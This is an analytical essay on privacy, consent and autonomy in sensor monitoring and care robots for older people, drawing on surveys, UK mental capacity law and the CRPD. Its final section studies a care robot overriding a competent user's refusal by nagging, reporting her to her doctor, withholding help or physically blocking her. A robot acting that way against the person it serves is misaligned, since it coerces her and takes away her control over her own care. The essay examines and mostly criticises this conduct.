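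A relative who already helps a person to the toilet learns little new from the robot's log. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, point out that a robot may collect information that a relative used to collect. If the robot then withholds it from her as confidential, she may feel that she ranks below the robot, and her resentment could make the person's care worse.

People's willingness to share personal information seems to depend on what it is and who receives it. In *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives*, a survey about smartphone data that was not specific to older people, 89% were comfortable sharing sleep data with their doctor but only 64% with their family. For mood, the figures were 82% and 51%. A participant in *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* did not want her daughter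 to follow her feelings through an app, and hesitated when asked whether she would like to see her own mother's data. Another participant would want others to know about a breakdown after three weeks alone, but not about a day when she couldn't be bothered to go to the coffee shop. In *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, homebound older adults preferred to give consent each time the system shared something, partly so that they could leave out embarrassing activities.

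The theory is less helpful where norms are missing or bad. Few families have had to decide who may see an automatic toilet log. And if a daughter has always opened her father's post, another intrusion may fit the family's norms. Nissenbaum's answer is to ask whether a flow of information serves the purposes and values of its setting. An occasional message that the father has been up more than usual would probably serve his care as well as the full log, and it would let him explain why himself.

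### What each sensor still reveals

Designers can reduce what a system collects by choosing a less revealing sensor, or by processing the signal on the device and sending out only the result.

| Sensor | What the raw signal shows | What remains after processing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Faces, bodies, visitors, letters on the table | Events such as "fall" or "two people in the kitchen" |
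| Thermal camera | Recognisable people and what they are doing | Events such as "left the bed" |
| Depth sensor | The three-dimensional shape of bodies and furniture | A silhouette, posture, walking speed |
| Lidar (laser pulses) | Outlines and distances | Falls, way of walking |
| Radar | Position and movement | Presence, falls, leaving the bed |
| Microphone | Everything anyone says nearby | A transcript, or events such as "shout" or "coughing" |

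Lahr and colleagues prefer sensors that cannot identify people, such as radar. This is an advantage in a corridor or a shared ward, but much less of one in a flat where one person lives, because the address already identifies the resident.

Processing on the device has a similar limit. It removes the picture of a naked man in his bathroom, which protects him from hackers and curious operators. But the line "02:10, toilet, six minutes" is just as embarrassing when it comes from radar, and his daughter can read it much faster than she could watch a night of video. The processing may also happen off the device. In Oh and colleagues' study, the sensor sent raw depth data to secure cloud storage, and the system produced the silhouettes from that data. Raw data can therefore leave the home even when the screen shows only silhouettes.

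Less revealing sensors can be less accurate. Lahr and colleagues report that more than half of radar fall alarms in nursing homes were false, although radar performed well in laboratories. Each false alarm may intrude on the resident by sending a carer into the room.

Users nevertheless care a lot about the type of sensor. In the focus groups for *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty*, 14 participants were uncomfortable with an ordinary camera at home, while all were more positive about a depth camera that showed only an outline. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017), a small study, asked whether people would feel they had privacy at home with a robot. Average agreement was 4.6 with a breath sensor, 3.1 with a microphone and 1.9 with a camera. These ratings measure how exposed people feel, which may differ from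 how much a sensor discloses. For example, a breath sensor that runs all night could reveal more about someone's health than a camera by the front door.

A robot can sometimes work without the data. The robot in *Say what you want, I'm not listening!* asks people questions to help them reflect, but its software does not interpret their answers, so it cannot anticipate their needs. Participants often mentioned how important it was that nobody recorded the conversation.

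### What people say about sharing and being watched

*Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey here, which 1,082 adults with an average age of 64 answered in June 2020. Only 15% were at least somewhat comfortable with a companion robot recording their conversations, yet 53% said they would probably or definitely want it to read their facial expressions. These answers can be consistent, because "recording" suggests that somebody could listen later, while "reading" suggests that nothing is kept. The second figure might well be lower if the robot stored the expressions. Respondents most often wanted these data to go to themselves, a spouse or partner, and a medical provider. Privacy was the most common topic in the written comments reported in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among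 older adults*. It came up in 45 comments, often together with worries about data security or use by other companies.

People are more positive about home sensors. Schoenfeld and colleagues surveyed 112 people aged 50 and over in the New York area between 2018 and 2022. About 80% would regularly share sensor data with health professionals, and a large majority would share it with family. Illness made them more comfortable about sharing it with professional carers and monitoring companies. Most participants had a college degree and were comfortable with technology, so older people in general may be less willing.

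Studies in which people live with a device can show more than surveys can. Some of Oh and colleagues' participants felt safer because somebody seemed to be watching over them. Others stopped walking around undressed or wore thick coats indoors, although some of them felt reassured when they learned that the sensor showed only a silhouette. Only two of the 30 used the word "privacy" when talking about being monitored, so a questionnaire that asked only about privacy concerns might have missed these changes in behavior.

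A robot can make people feel watched even when it is doing nothing. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 16 studies, mentions this finding from a single study with three participants. In *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being*, some students disliked an idle robot that followed their faces or turned towards sudden noises. One of the five women who lived with RoBoHoN for 18 months sometimes felt "watched". She also made the robot a cushion and wanted to keep the robot, so people can evidently dislike feeling watched and still want a robot's company.

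Yet people seem to worry less about robots than about cameras. *Privacy at Home* (2020) describes an experiment by Caine, Šabanović and Carter in which older adults did more to protect their privacy around a camera than around a mobile robot. In Wangmo and colleagues' interviews, people raised constant surveillance as a concern about wearables and home sensors but not about the robot Pepper. One relative said that you can put a robot away, whereas the sensors always run. The researchers call this a blind spot. They are probably right, because a robot with a camera can record as much as a camera on the wall and can also follow someone into the next room.

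### Whether acceptance is a free choice

*Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders* (Green, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports "surprisingly permissive" attitudes to surveillance and data storage. Respondents broadly accepted infrared cameras and the tracking of people's skeletal outlines, and many put safety ahead of privacy. However, the answers date from 2023, and 90 of the 116 respondents were relatives or friends who cared for someone with dementia, while only 11 had dementia themselves. The survey therefore mostly shows what carers would accept on someone else's behalf. One participant's hesitation over her mother's data suggests that people judge monitoring differently when they are the ones watching.

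Acceptance also depends on circumstances. Schoenfeld and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with sensors when they imagined being ill or home alone, and much more willing to have several in the bathroom when they were ill. This may be sensible, since sensors are more useful then. But someone who is ill and alone also has fewer alternatives, and may agree to a sensor because nobody has offered to visit. Lahr and colleagues note that patients accept intrusions on their privacy if this makes life easier for the relatives who care for them. Patients may do this out of generosity or out of guilt about being a burden.

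People may also not fully understand what they are accepting. One participant in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* said he had not thought about privacy because "I would never communicate any details to such a machine". The researchers had told participants that the robot used cameras and that operators could connect to it. He seems to have thought that privacy depended on what he told the robot, but it could learn a lot about him even if he told it nothing.

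Studies can also lose the people who object most. Oh and colleagues interviewed only people who had kept the sensor for the full year. Of the 78 people who enrolled, two died and nine withdrew for reasons including technical problems and personal circumstances.

A better test of preference would offer people an alternative, such as a daily visit or an alarm button, and show them a week of their own data before they chose. If most still picked the sensor, that would be good evidence that they wanted it. Without an alternative, high acceptance shows mainly that people prefer monitoring to no help.

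### Carers and visitors

Sensors in someone's home also monitor everyone who comes in. In a study by Oh and colleagues, participants' friends and relatives asked whether the device was recording them, and the participants had to explain what it was for. A visitor who objects can leave, but a paid carer may have to give up the job.

Some people want robots to monitor carers. A relative in Green and colleagues' survey suggested regular spot checks to show that care-home staff treated residents with respect, and a respondent with dementia wanted recordings that could reveal abuse. But professional carers in Wangmo and colleagues' study felt mistrusted, and one called such checks "very unpleasant" even though she had done nothing wrong.

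Jenkins and Draper examined robots' monitoring of both older people and their carers, using 21 focus groups in which 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in the UK, France and the Netherlands discussed fictional cases. They think it "seems legitimate" to use a robot to police care, because older people should not have to put up with neglect. But they warn that an older person who knows the robot is checking on the nurse may lose faith in the nurse. This is a serious harm when the nurse is good, as most presumably are. Monitoring carers is easier to defend when the older person asks for it or there is a specific suspicion than when the robot does it all the time as a precaution.

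The opposite problem arises in the fictional case of Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. She likes the robot's reminders to take her antibiotics but ignores the ones to raise her leg, and she misleads her nurse about how much she moves. The older participants were the most open to the robot telling the nurse, which surprised Jenkins and Draper because older people would be the ones losing privacy. One said that otherwise there was no point in having the robot. Others in the older groups called such monitoring "unethical" or "Big Brotherish". A professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than the robot announcing that she had refused three times.

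Jenkins and Draper do not rule out such reports, and they put safety ahead of the robot's role as a companion. But they want the older person to decide in advance what happens to the information, and to revisit that decision from time to time. She might decide, for example, that carers will look at it only when she is present. They also recognise that a companion which reports on its user may lose her trust. Marie might then start avoiding the robot, and the nurse would know less than before.

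One Dutch carer trusted robots' reports because robots, unlike people, "cannot cheat". But even an accurate log of people's answers includes any false ones, as Remindful's did. A nurse who treats such a log as proof could believe a false answer or accuse an honest patient.

### Sensors in place of staff checks

Monitoring can also give people more privacy if it replaces something more intrusive. Some nurses consider constant observation by staff the only way to stop hospital patients with dementia from falling. Lahr and colleagues argue that this intrudes heavily on privacy, and that a sensor that cannot identify anyone may be a good compromise. They also argue that a bed sensor clearly gives a person more freedom if it means staff no longer tie them down. Participant 19 in Wangmo and colleagues' study, an older adult, saw no need for a camera yet, but might welcome one when bedridden if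 it saved the nurse from constantly checking.

This argument can hold even when there are false alarms. Suppose night staff look in on a resident four times a night, or 28 times a week. If a radar sensor replaces these checks and raises two real alarms and three false ones a week, staff enter the room five times instead of 28. Even the South Australian cameras raised only about four unverified alerts per resident a week.

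The benefit depends on staff stopping the checks. If a home installs the sensor and keeps the checks, residents have less privacy than before. Stopping the checks removes an intrusion, but it may also deprive residents of company. A professional carer in Wangmo and colleagues' study worried that staff would use cameras to decide whether someone's need was urgent enough for a visit, and that they could not really judge this from outside the room. Lahr and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these sensors shows only that they are feasible. They cite encouraging preliminary results in which falls dropped by half, but these are evidence about safety, not privacy.

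Replacing a nurse's night checks with a sensor spares a woman the visits, but the sensor can keep a minute-by-minute record of her for years. A nurse who sees her asleep at 2 a.m. has probably forgotten it by morning. The privacy argument for sensors is therefore strongest for one that raises an alarm and stores nothing. Such a sensor can call for help when she falls, but without a record it cannot learn that she usually gets up at 2 a.m. and turn on the light beforehand.

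## Can a person consent to a system that keeps learning, and who decides when memory fails?

A nurse can explain in a minute that a simple bed alarm rings if the user gets up at night and that someone will then come. Nobody can give as complete an explanation of a sensor that learns its user's habits, because what it infers will depend on how she lives over the next few months. She can still consent to it, but signing a form on the day of installation does much less to establish her consent than it would for the alarm.

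Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely, and can change their mind later.

### How a learning system strains each condition

People consent with incomplete information from the start. A man might agree to motion sensors because he is afraid of falling, and find a year later that the system now uses the same readings to calculate a sleep score. Only the software has changed, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list updates among the jobs of the vendor, whom he has probably never met. Lahr and colleagues point out that relatives who consent on someone's behalf may not know what the system collects or who can see it either.

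A person can consent in advance to kinds of inference and to who hears about them, but not to every individual inference. For example, a man might agree to let the system infer that he has fallen and ring his daughter. If an update lets the system draw conclusions about his sleep or memory, or share its conclusions with someone new, somebody has to ask him again. Asking about every minor update would work less well, because people who get constant requests soon agree without reading them.

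To understand the system, he needs to know who might ring him or come in and what they will already know about him, but not how machine learning works. Remembering this is harder. Lahr and colleagues warn that people are more likely to forget a sensor they hardly notice. But they also favour inconspicuous sensors, because visible ones can mark a person out as ill, and they advise against a sign on the outside of the door. A label inside the room would remind him without telling everyone in the corridor.

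Whether a person can choose freely depends on what happens if they refuse. Lahr and colleagues want unobtrusive sensors to become a clinical standard for people with dementia, especially those likely to fall, and consider them indispensable in short-staffed hospitals and nursing homes. If the sensor is standard, a resident who refuses it is asking for an exception, perhaps an extra check at night, and she may fear losing her place. At home the pressure is usually gentler. A father may agree mainly so that his daughter can sleep, which is a good reason if he knows he could have said no.

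A user can withdraw consent to a wearable device by taking it off. With a sensor on the wall, he has to ask someone to switch it off or stay out of its range, and he can do neither if he has forgotten it exists. Switching the sensor off does not delete the profile the system has already learned. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend controls that let people review, pause or reset what a system has adapted to. Separate controls for separate functions would also help, so that he could turn off the sleep score and keep the fall alarm.

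### Capacity for one decision at one time

Consent also requires decision-making capacity. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines capacity in relation to a particular matter at "the material time". People are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision by any means. They lack capacity only if this inability results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

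Retaining the relevant information for a short time can be enough to make a valid decision. A woman hears that the box by her bed will ring her son if she falls, thinks about it and declines it. Her decision may well be valid, even if she has forgotten the conversation by lunch. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, so someone also has to tell her that without the box she might lie on the floor until morning after a fall.

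A home system usually involves several decisions. A woman may be able to decide whether she wants the device in her bedroom but not whether its maker may use her data to develop products. If her family asks her for one signature covering everything, they may take her confusion about the data policy as proof that she cannot decide about the device.

### The steps of the Mental Capacity Act

The Act has five principles, which apply to a sensor in much the same way as to any other part of someone's care:

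1. **Presume capacity.** Her family and carers must assume that she can decide unless the evidence shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she can't. Her age or diagnosis is not enough.
2. **Support the decision.** They must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* mention comfortable surroundings and an expert who helps her express her views. For a fall sensor, her son could lie down on the bedroom floor and let her hear the phone ring.
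3. **Allow unwise decisions.** A choice that her family considers foolish does not show that she lacks capacity.
4. **Act in her best interests.** This applies only once she cannot make the decision herself.
5. **Look for a less restrictive option.** Before acting for her, they must consider whether something that restricts her less would work as well.

Under the Act, her best interests include more than safety. The person deciding must involve her as fully as possible and consider whether she is likely to regain capacity. They must also consider her beliefs, values, and past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity. Where practicable, they must consult her carers and anyone she has named. The Act does not rank these considerations, so two conscientious families could reach opposite decisions about the same sensor.

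Carers who reasonably believe that a person lacks capacity, and that they are acting in her best interests, are in the same legal position as if she had consented, although they remain liable for negligence. Any restraint must also be necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Restricting her movement counts as restraint even if she does not resist. A bed sensor does not itself restrain her, but a carer who sends her back to bed whenever the alarm sounds may be doing so. Lahr and colleagues want staff to use the alarm to help people do what they got up to do.

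Professionals must also have regard to two codes of practice, from 2007 and 2009. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the government has never updated either, and both are out of date in significant ways. They presumably offer little help with software that changes after installation.

### Article 12 and the dispute over best interests

By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to hold and exercise rights, while mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, argued in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that a lack of mental capacity never justifies denying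 someone legal capacity.

The Committee objects to tests like the one in the Act because it believes people apply them in a discriminatory way and doubts that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. It calls instead for supported decision-making, in which people the person trusts help them reach and express a decision, and the person can end that help at any time. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the Committee says others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". It holds that an adult's best interests are never the right standard.

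The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has since hardened this position. Its original text listed three features of the systems it wants states to abolish, joined by "and". In 2018 it changed "and" to "or", so any one of the three is now enough, including that others decide on the basis of objective best interests. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the Committee was still telling governments in 2025 to abolish all substituted decision-making.

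Martin, Michalowski and colleagues partly agreed in *Achieving CRPD Compliance* (2014), a report to the UK Ministry of Justice. They thought the Act discriminates by mentioning impairments of the mind or brain, because if two people are equally unable to weigh up a decision, only the one with an impairment loses the right to make it. They also found that the best-interests rules give too little protection to a person's own wishes.

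However, they rejected the claim that states must abolish best-interests decisions. A test of decision-making ability excludes disabled people more often than others, as the bar exam does, but unequal effects can be lawful if there is a reasonable and objective justification. They proposed a presumption that decision-makers follow the person's wishes wherever these are reasonably clear, unless there is sufficient reason not to. *Best interests in the mental capacity act* (2016) also argues for giving wishes more legal weight while still allowing others to make some decisions.

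The Committee's case is most convincing when relatives know exactly what someone wants and overrule her because they think they know better, and less convincing when the evidence about her wishes conflicts. Somebody then has to choose between interpretations, and Skowron, a legal scholar at York, notes that the Committee has given little guidance on how to do so. He warns against assuming that the "best" interpretation is simply the most accurate one. A daughter who wants to keep a sensor could argue that it reflects her mother's will about as easily as she could argue that it serves her mother's best interests.

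### Reading assent and dissent

People who can't follow an explanation can often still show what they like. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on two studies in Canadian care homes. Ten people with dementia took part in a study of Paro, a robotic seal, and 36 residents took part in a study of Lovot, a robot that rolls up to people to be hugged. Ethics boards usually look for a signature at the start, but Hung and colleagues recommend continuing consent, in which researchers and staff ask again throughout and watch for signs that the person has had enough.

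One study describes a resident, called Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia and no relative who could sign for him, so the usual rules would have excluded him. A care aide noticed that a resident in this situation smiled and leaned forward whenever other people played with the robot, and argued that he should take part. During the sessions, staff and researchers treated laughing or reaching for the robot as assent, and turning away as a sign of discomfort.

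This is fairer than leaving him out, but leaning towards a Lovot shows only that he likes it, not that he accepts its cameras and microphones, which he may not know about. The people who interpreted his behaviour also hoped that the robot would help him. Their reading would be more reliable with an observer who had no stake in the project and a list, made beforehand, of how he usually shows displeasure.

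Staff can also wrongly assume that someone has no interest. In one home, staff invited only English speakers to the Paro sessions. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, watched and smiled from her seat. When a researcher invited her, she hugged the robot seal and told it about her white cat.

After the project, the researchers left a Paro robotic seal at the home and later found that staff had been giving it to residents without supervision. The seal did no harm, but presumably nobody was watching for residents who turned away from it. Checking that residents still consent takes staff time, and the checks can lapse without anyone deciding to stop them.

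Behaviour is harder still to interpret with ambient sensing, because the person has nothing to lean towards. A man who has forgotten the sensor on his wall looks just as content as one who is glad of it. Someone has to point it out to him now and then and see how he reacts to learn anything from his behaviour.

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court considered whether showing contentment can count as consent. *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) concerned adults who lack capacity to decide where they live and how others care for them, and whose care may amount to confinement. *The AGNI Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026), by 39 Essex Chambers, explains that a proposed code of practice would let professionals treat words or conduct that show contentment as consent. It reports that the court set aside its 2014 Cheshire West decision and held that people without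 this capacity can consent to what would otherwise be a deprivation of liberty. *UK Supreme Court on Deprivation Of Liberty* (2026), a summary by barristers at 4PB, states that "Capacity and 'valid consent' are not the same thing."

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) confirmed that the change applied immediately throughout the UK. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that had intervened in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The ruling does give legal effect to what people can express without first making them pass a test, which is close to what the UN Committee wants. But a resident may seem content because she has stopped expecting anything else, and if her contentment counts as consent,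 she can lose the independent checks that come with a deprivation of liberty.

The ruling is about confinement, so it does not settle whether a home may record a contented resident. Privacy falls instead under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that a judge has begun to work out what this right requires for people who are not deprived of their liberty, most recently in a case about twin sisters.

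### Advance statements and proxies

Someone who expects to lose capacity can write down what they want. Under the Act, whoever decides later must consider the statement but does not have to follow it. Advance decisions to refuse medical treatment have much greater force, but a sensor on the wall probably does not count as treatment. The UN Committee wants others to follow such statements, and wants the person to specify when a statement takes effect and when it stops, rather than have this depend on an assessment of capacity.

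A list of approved devices would soon be useless, because nobody in 2026 can describe what a company will be selling in 2030. A statement of reasons and limits would last longer. A woman could write that she would accept monitoring if it kept her out of a care home, that her children are not to know about her nights, and that the device should be taken away if she keeps unplugging it. The last instruction is the most useful because her family can use it to recognise that she has changed her mind.

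If there is no statement, the decision often falls to a relative. Lahr and colleagues report that relatives in Switzerland have a legal right to decide for a patient who lacks capacity, and that this role entitles them to see some of the sensor data. In England and Wales, relatives can expect to be consulted where practicable, but they have authority over someone's care only if they hold a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare or a court appoints them as a deputy. An attorney can make welfare decisions only when the person lacks capacity, or the attorney reasonably believes so, and must act in the person's best interests.

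A relative who agrees to monitoring on someone's behalf often receives the data, and the UN Committee warns that people who decide for others usually gain access to a wide range of personal information. Relatives may also want different things from the same machine. In one study of a telepresence robot, reviewed by Sirizi and colleagues, people with dementia prioritized medication reminders and emergency calls, while caregivers and health professionals valued remote monitoring. A son can want the best for his mother and still choose the option that eases his own worry. It helps to ask him what she would have said, as Lahr and colleagues recommend, and to send the alerts to someone else.

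Lahr and colleagues also argue that hospital staff may sometimes use a sensor without valid consent when patients with advanced dementia cannot consent, are likely to fall and do not notice the danger. They recommend an unobtrusive sensor that alerts a nurse when the patient starts to get out of bed, with regular reviews of whether the patient still needs it. They note that intensive care staff already monitor patients extensively and assume consent. The argument is persuasive for a short hospital stay with a nurse nearby, but weaker for a bedroom at home, where the sensor might run for years and the person it alerts may live an hour away.

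### People who never agreed

One person's consent cannot cover anyone else. A spouse is the most exposed. A husband, for example, can't avoid a microphone in his own hall, and it picks up both sides of a quarrel. He needs his own say, including over what the system sends to the children.

Room-mates in a care home are a harder case. If a room-mate lacks capacity, staff would have to show that recording her is in her own best interests, not just those of the woman in the next bed, and she may gain nothing from it. A pressure sensor under one mattress avoids most of the problem that a camera covering the whole room creates.

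Lahr and colleagues say that staff must tell visitors about recordings that might identify them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend visible mute controls, which would let a host switch off the microphone while a friend is there, ideally leaving the fall sensor on.

A care worker's signed consent means little if she could lose her job for refusing. Clear limits on how managers may use the data would protect her better. Lahr and colleagues, for instance, are wary of detailed records of the time staff spend in the break room.

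### One sensor over four years

In an invented example, Ruth is 77 and lives with her husband Alan. She is well but has fallen once in the bedroom. She and Alan agree to a depth sensor there that calls their daughter Claire if someone falls. Ruth writes down that she wants to stay at home for as long as possible and that her nights are nobody's business. All the approaches would accept this consent.

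In the second year, Ruth has early dementia. An update starts sending Claire a nightly report on Ruth's sleep and trips to the bathroom, which Ruth never agreed to. When Alan shows Ruth one of the reports, she understands it and wants them to stop. Claire thinks stopping them is unwise because they might reveal an infection early. Under both the Act and Article 12, the reports stop and the fall alarm stays.

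By the third year, Ruth no longer remembers what the box is for. When Alan explains, she says it's fine but forgets within minutes. She may still have capacity for this decision under the Act. Alan labels the box and points it out every few weeks to see whether she still seems happy with it.

In the fourth year, Ruth starts hanging a towel over the sensor in the evenings. Alan takes it down and she puts it back. When he explains what the sensor does, she loses track before he finishes.

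Alan first has to find out why Claire's mother covers the box with a towel. Perhaps a small light on the box keeps her awake, or she wants somewhere to dry the towel. He can put tape over the light and give her a hook. If she still covers the box, she probably objects to the box itself. Claire could replace it with a radar sensor, which works through cloth, but this would override the clearest refusal her mother can still make.

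| Approach | What the household would do about the towel |
|---|---|
| *Mental Capacity Act 2005* | Explain again at her best time of day. If she can decide and says no, switch the sensor off. If she can't, weigh the towel against her written statement, look for something less restrictive and decide in her best interests. |
| UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | Skip the capacity test and help her show what she wants. If this remains unclear, follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. |
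| Martin and colleagues | Follow the Act, but presume that her wishes decide the matter, and keep the sensor only for a strong reason. |
| Hung and colleagues | Treat the towel as dissent and switch the sensor off for now. Perhaps offer it again another day, and watch how she reacts. |
| Lahr and colleagues | Ask Alan and Claire what she would have wanted. If she is very likely to fall, consider an unobtrusive bed sensor without her consent, and review it regularly. |

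The last two rows extend advice about care homes and hospitals to a private house, where switching off a fall alarm can have worse consequences than putting away a robotic seal.

In this household, switching the sensor off is probably right. Alan sleeps in the same room and would hear most falls, there is no firm evidence that fall detectors reduce injuries, and Ruth objects to the box evening after evening. If she lived alone and had spent a night on the floor last month, the case for some kind of sensor would be much stronger, and her written wish to stay at home would support it. The UN Committee's approach could also allow a sensor in that case, but Claire would have to show that staying at home still matters more to her mother than getting rid of the box.

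## May a robot act against what a person says?

Edith, an invented woman of 82, lives alone and is able to make her own decisions. Every morning a care robot reminds her to take a blood-pressure tablet. The tablet lowers her risk of a stroke but leaves her light-headed until lunch, and today she tells the robot that she won't take it. The robot could respond in several ways, which run roughly from the mildest to the most forceful:

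| Response | What the robot does about the tablet | What Edith can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her what the tablet is for and what could happen without it | Decide, with more to go on |
| Remind | Mentions the tablet once, when the next one is due | Say no again |
| Repeat | Asks every ten minutes after she has said no | Keep saying no, if she can stand the interruptions |
| Persuade | Gives her reasons to change her mind | Answer them, or end the conversation |
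| Report to others | Emails her doctor or her daughter | Leave the tablet, but not keep this to herself |
| Withhold | Refuses to bring her tea until she takes it | Leave the tablet and go without the tea |
| Physically prevent | Blocks the kitchen door until she has swallowed it | Very little, unless she can get past the robot |

The order is only rough, since an hour of repeated questions could bother Edith more than one email to a doctor she trusts. Even the mild responses can go wrong. In 2008 a panel on machine ethics watched a video of a mobile robot that did little except set and give reminders, and still found several questionable practices, according to the blog Moral Machines (2008).

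Researchers often study a less clear-cut case than Edith's. In the "Medication Dilemma" simulated in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a resident snoozes one reminder and acknowledges the next, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. One option is a follow-up reminder that encourages the resident to take the medicine but leaves them free not to. This is sensible because the resident has not refused the medicine. They may have forgotten on the way to the kitchen, or the sensor may have missed the tablet. A follow-up reminder is much less useful in Edith's case because she has said no.

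Repeating a reminder can turn it into pressure. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report on the same 21 focus groups of older people and carers that Jenkins and Draper used. Some participants valued a robot's ability to keep going when a human carer would give up. But a robot that gets people to comply merely by wearing them down is coercing them rather than persuading them.

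Withholding help puts the most pressure on the people who depend on it most. If Edith can make her own tea, she loses little when the robot refuses to bring it, but someone who can't get out of a chair has to go without. The focus groups discussed the fictional case of Nina, whose robot stops helping until she says please, and one participant called this "awful". Others worried that Marie, the woman with leg ulcers, would become dehydrated if her robot tried to make her walk by refusing to fetch drinks.

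It is almost impossible to justify using a robot to physically force a competent adult to swallow a tablet she has refused. Force is easier to defend when it stops someone from taking too much. If someone has forgotten that she took her tablet at eight, a locked dispenser prevents a double dose. This is soft paternalism, because she would not want the double dose herself.

### The Andersons' reminder robot

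The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to give a robot an ethical principle for deciding how far to go in reminding patients to take their medicine. Their method, explained in the 2010 Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, starts from prima facie duties, which people should normally follow but which a more pressing duty can override. The robot has duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, prevent the harm of missing it, and respect the patient's autonomy. The 2020 survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* traces these duties to the four principles of medical ethics proposed by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

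Before the robot starts, an overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time for the medicine and four estimates:

- the greatest harm that missing it could cause
- how long that harm would take to develop
- the greatest good the medicine could do
- how long it would take for that good to be lost

As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each action would satisfy or violate the three duties. It reminds the patient once its principle ranks reminding above not reminding. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

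As a hypothetical example, suppose harm rises steadily and the robot emails the doctor when harm reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the doctor enters a maximum harm of 2 after six hours for one medicine, the robot sends the email after three hours. If the maximum for Edith's tablet is 1 after two days, the robot accepts her refusal for two days before it tells anyone.

The Andersons used a machine-learning program to derive the principle from cases in which people had already judged what was right. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The Andersons then programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk and send the email. As far as they knew, Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to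 determine its actions.

A later version chose between six actions and weighed seven duties. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes tests of it on a simulator for Nao robots. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the scores for one moment in the robot's day. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means that it violates it. This table omits the three duties that scored 0 for every action.

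| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready (battery) | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The software compares the actions in pairs. Reminding scores 2 points higher than notifying on both commitments and autonomy, and 1 point lower on readiness. The learned principle determines whether these differences favour reminding, and in this case they did. Notifying reduces autonomy twice as much as warning does, which seems right, since a warning stays between the robot and the patient.

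The demonstration shows that software can delay a report according to what is at stake, which is much better than an alert after every missed dose. But the doctor provides all the estimates of harm and benefit. Edith objects that the tablet makes her light-headed, and the doctor has nowhere to enter this, so the robot can respect her refusal for a while but cannot take her reason into account.

The original robot was also designed on the assumption that the patient was competent, so reporting a refusal for the patient's own good is hard paternalism unless the patient agreed to such reports beforehand. The Andersons' later robot had a duty to look for signs of incapacity, according to their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They also argue there that machines should not work autonomously in any area where people disagree about what is right. This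 is a good rule, but it may exclude part of their own example. Most ethicists would probably agree that a robot may remind Edith once, but far fewer would agree that it may email her doctor after she has said no.

### Putting autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014) argue in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* that older people should have the same freedom as other adults unless something about their age makes them less able to run their own lives. Stiff joints and ordinary forgetfulness do not have that effect. The argument starts from how people treat other adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but her disapproval does not normally settle whom he may see.

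Sorell and Draper's framework is for frail older people who live alone and have decision-making capacity. It has six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy should normally prevail. Someone who would rather risk a week of bruises than stay in a chair may get up, so the user should be able to turn off a robot's prompts to use a walking frame. Safety can outweigh autonomy only when the possible harm is major. They set this threshold high because a cautious safety policy could otherwise leave an older person with no choices.

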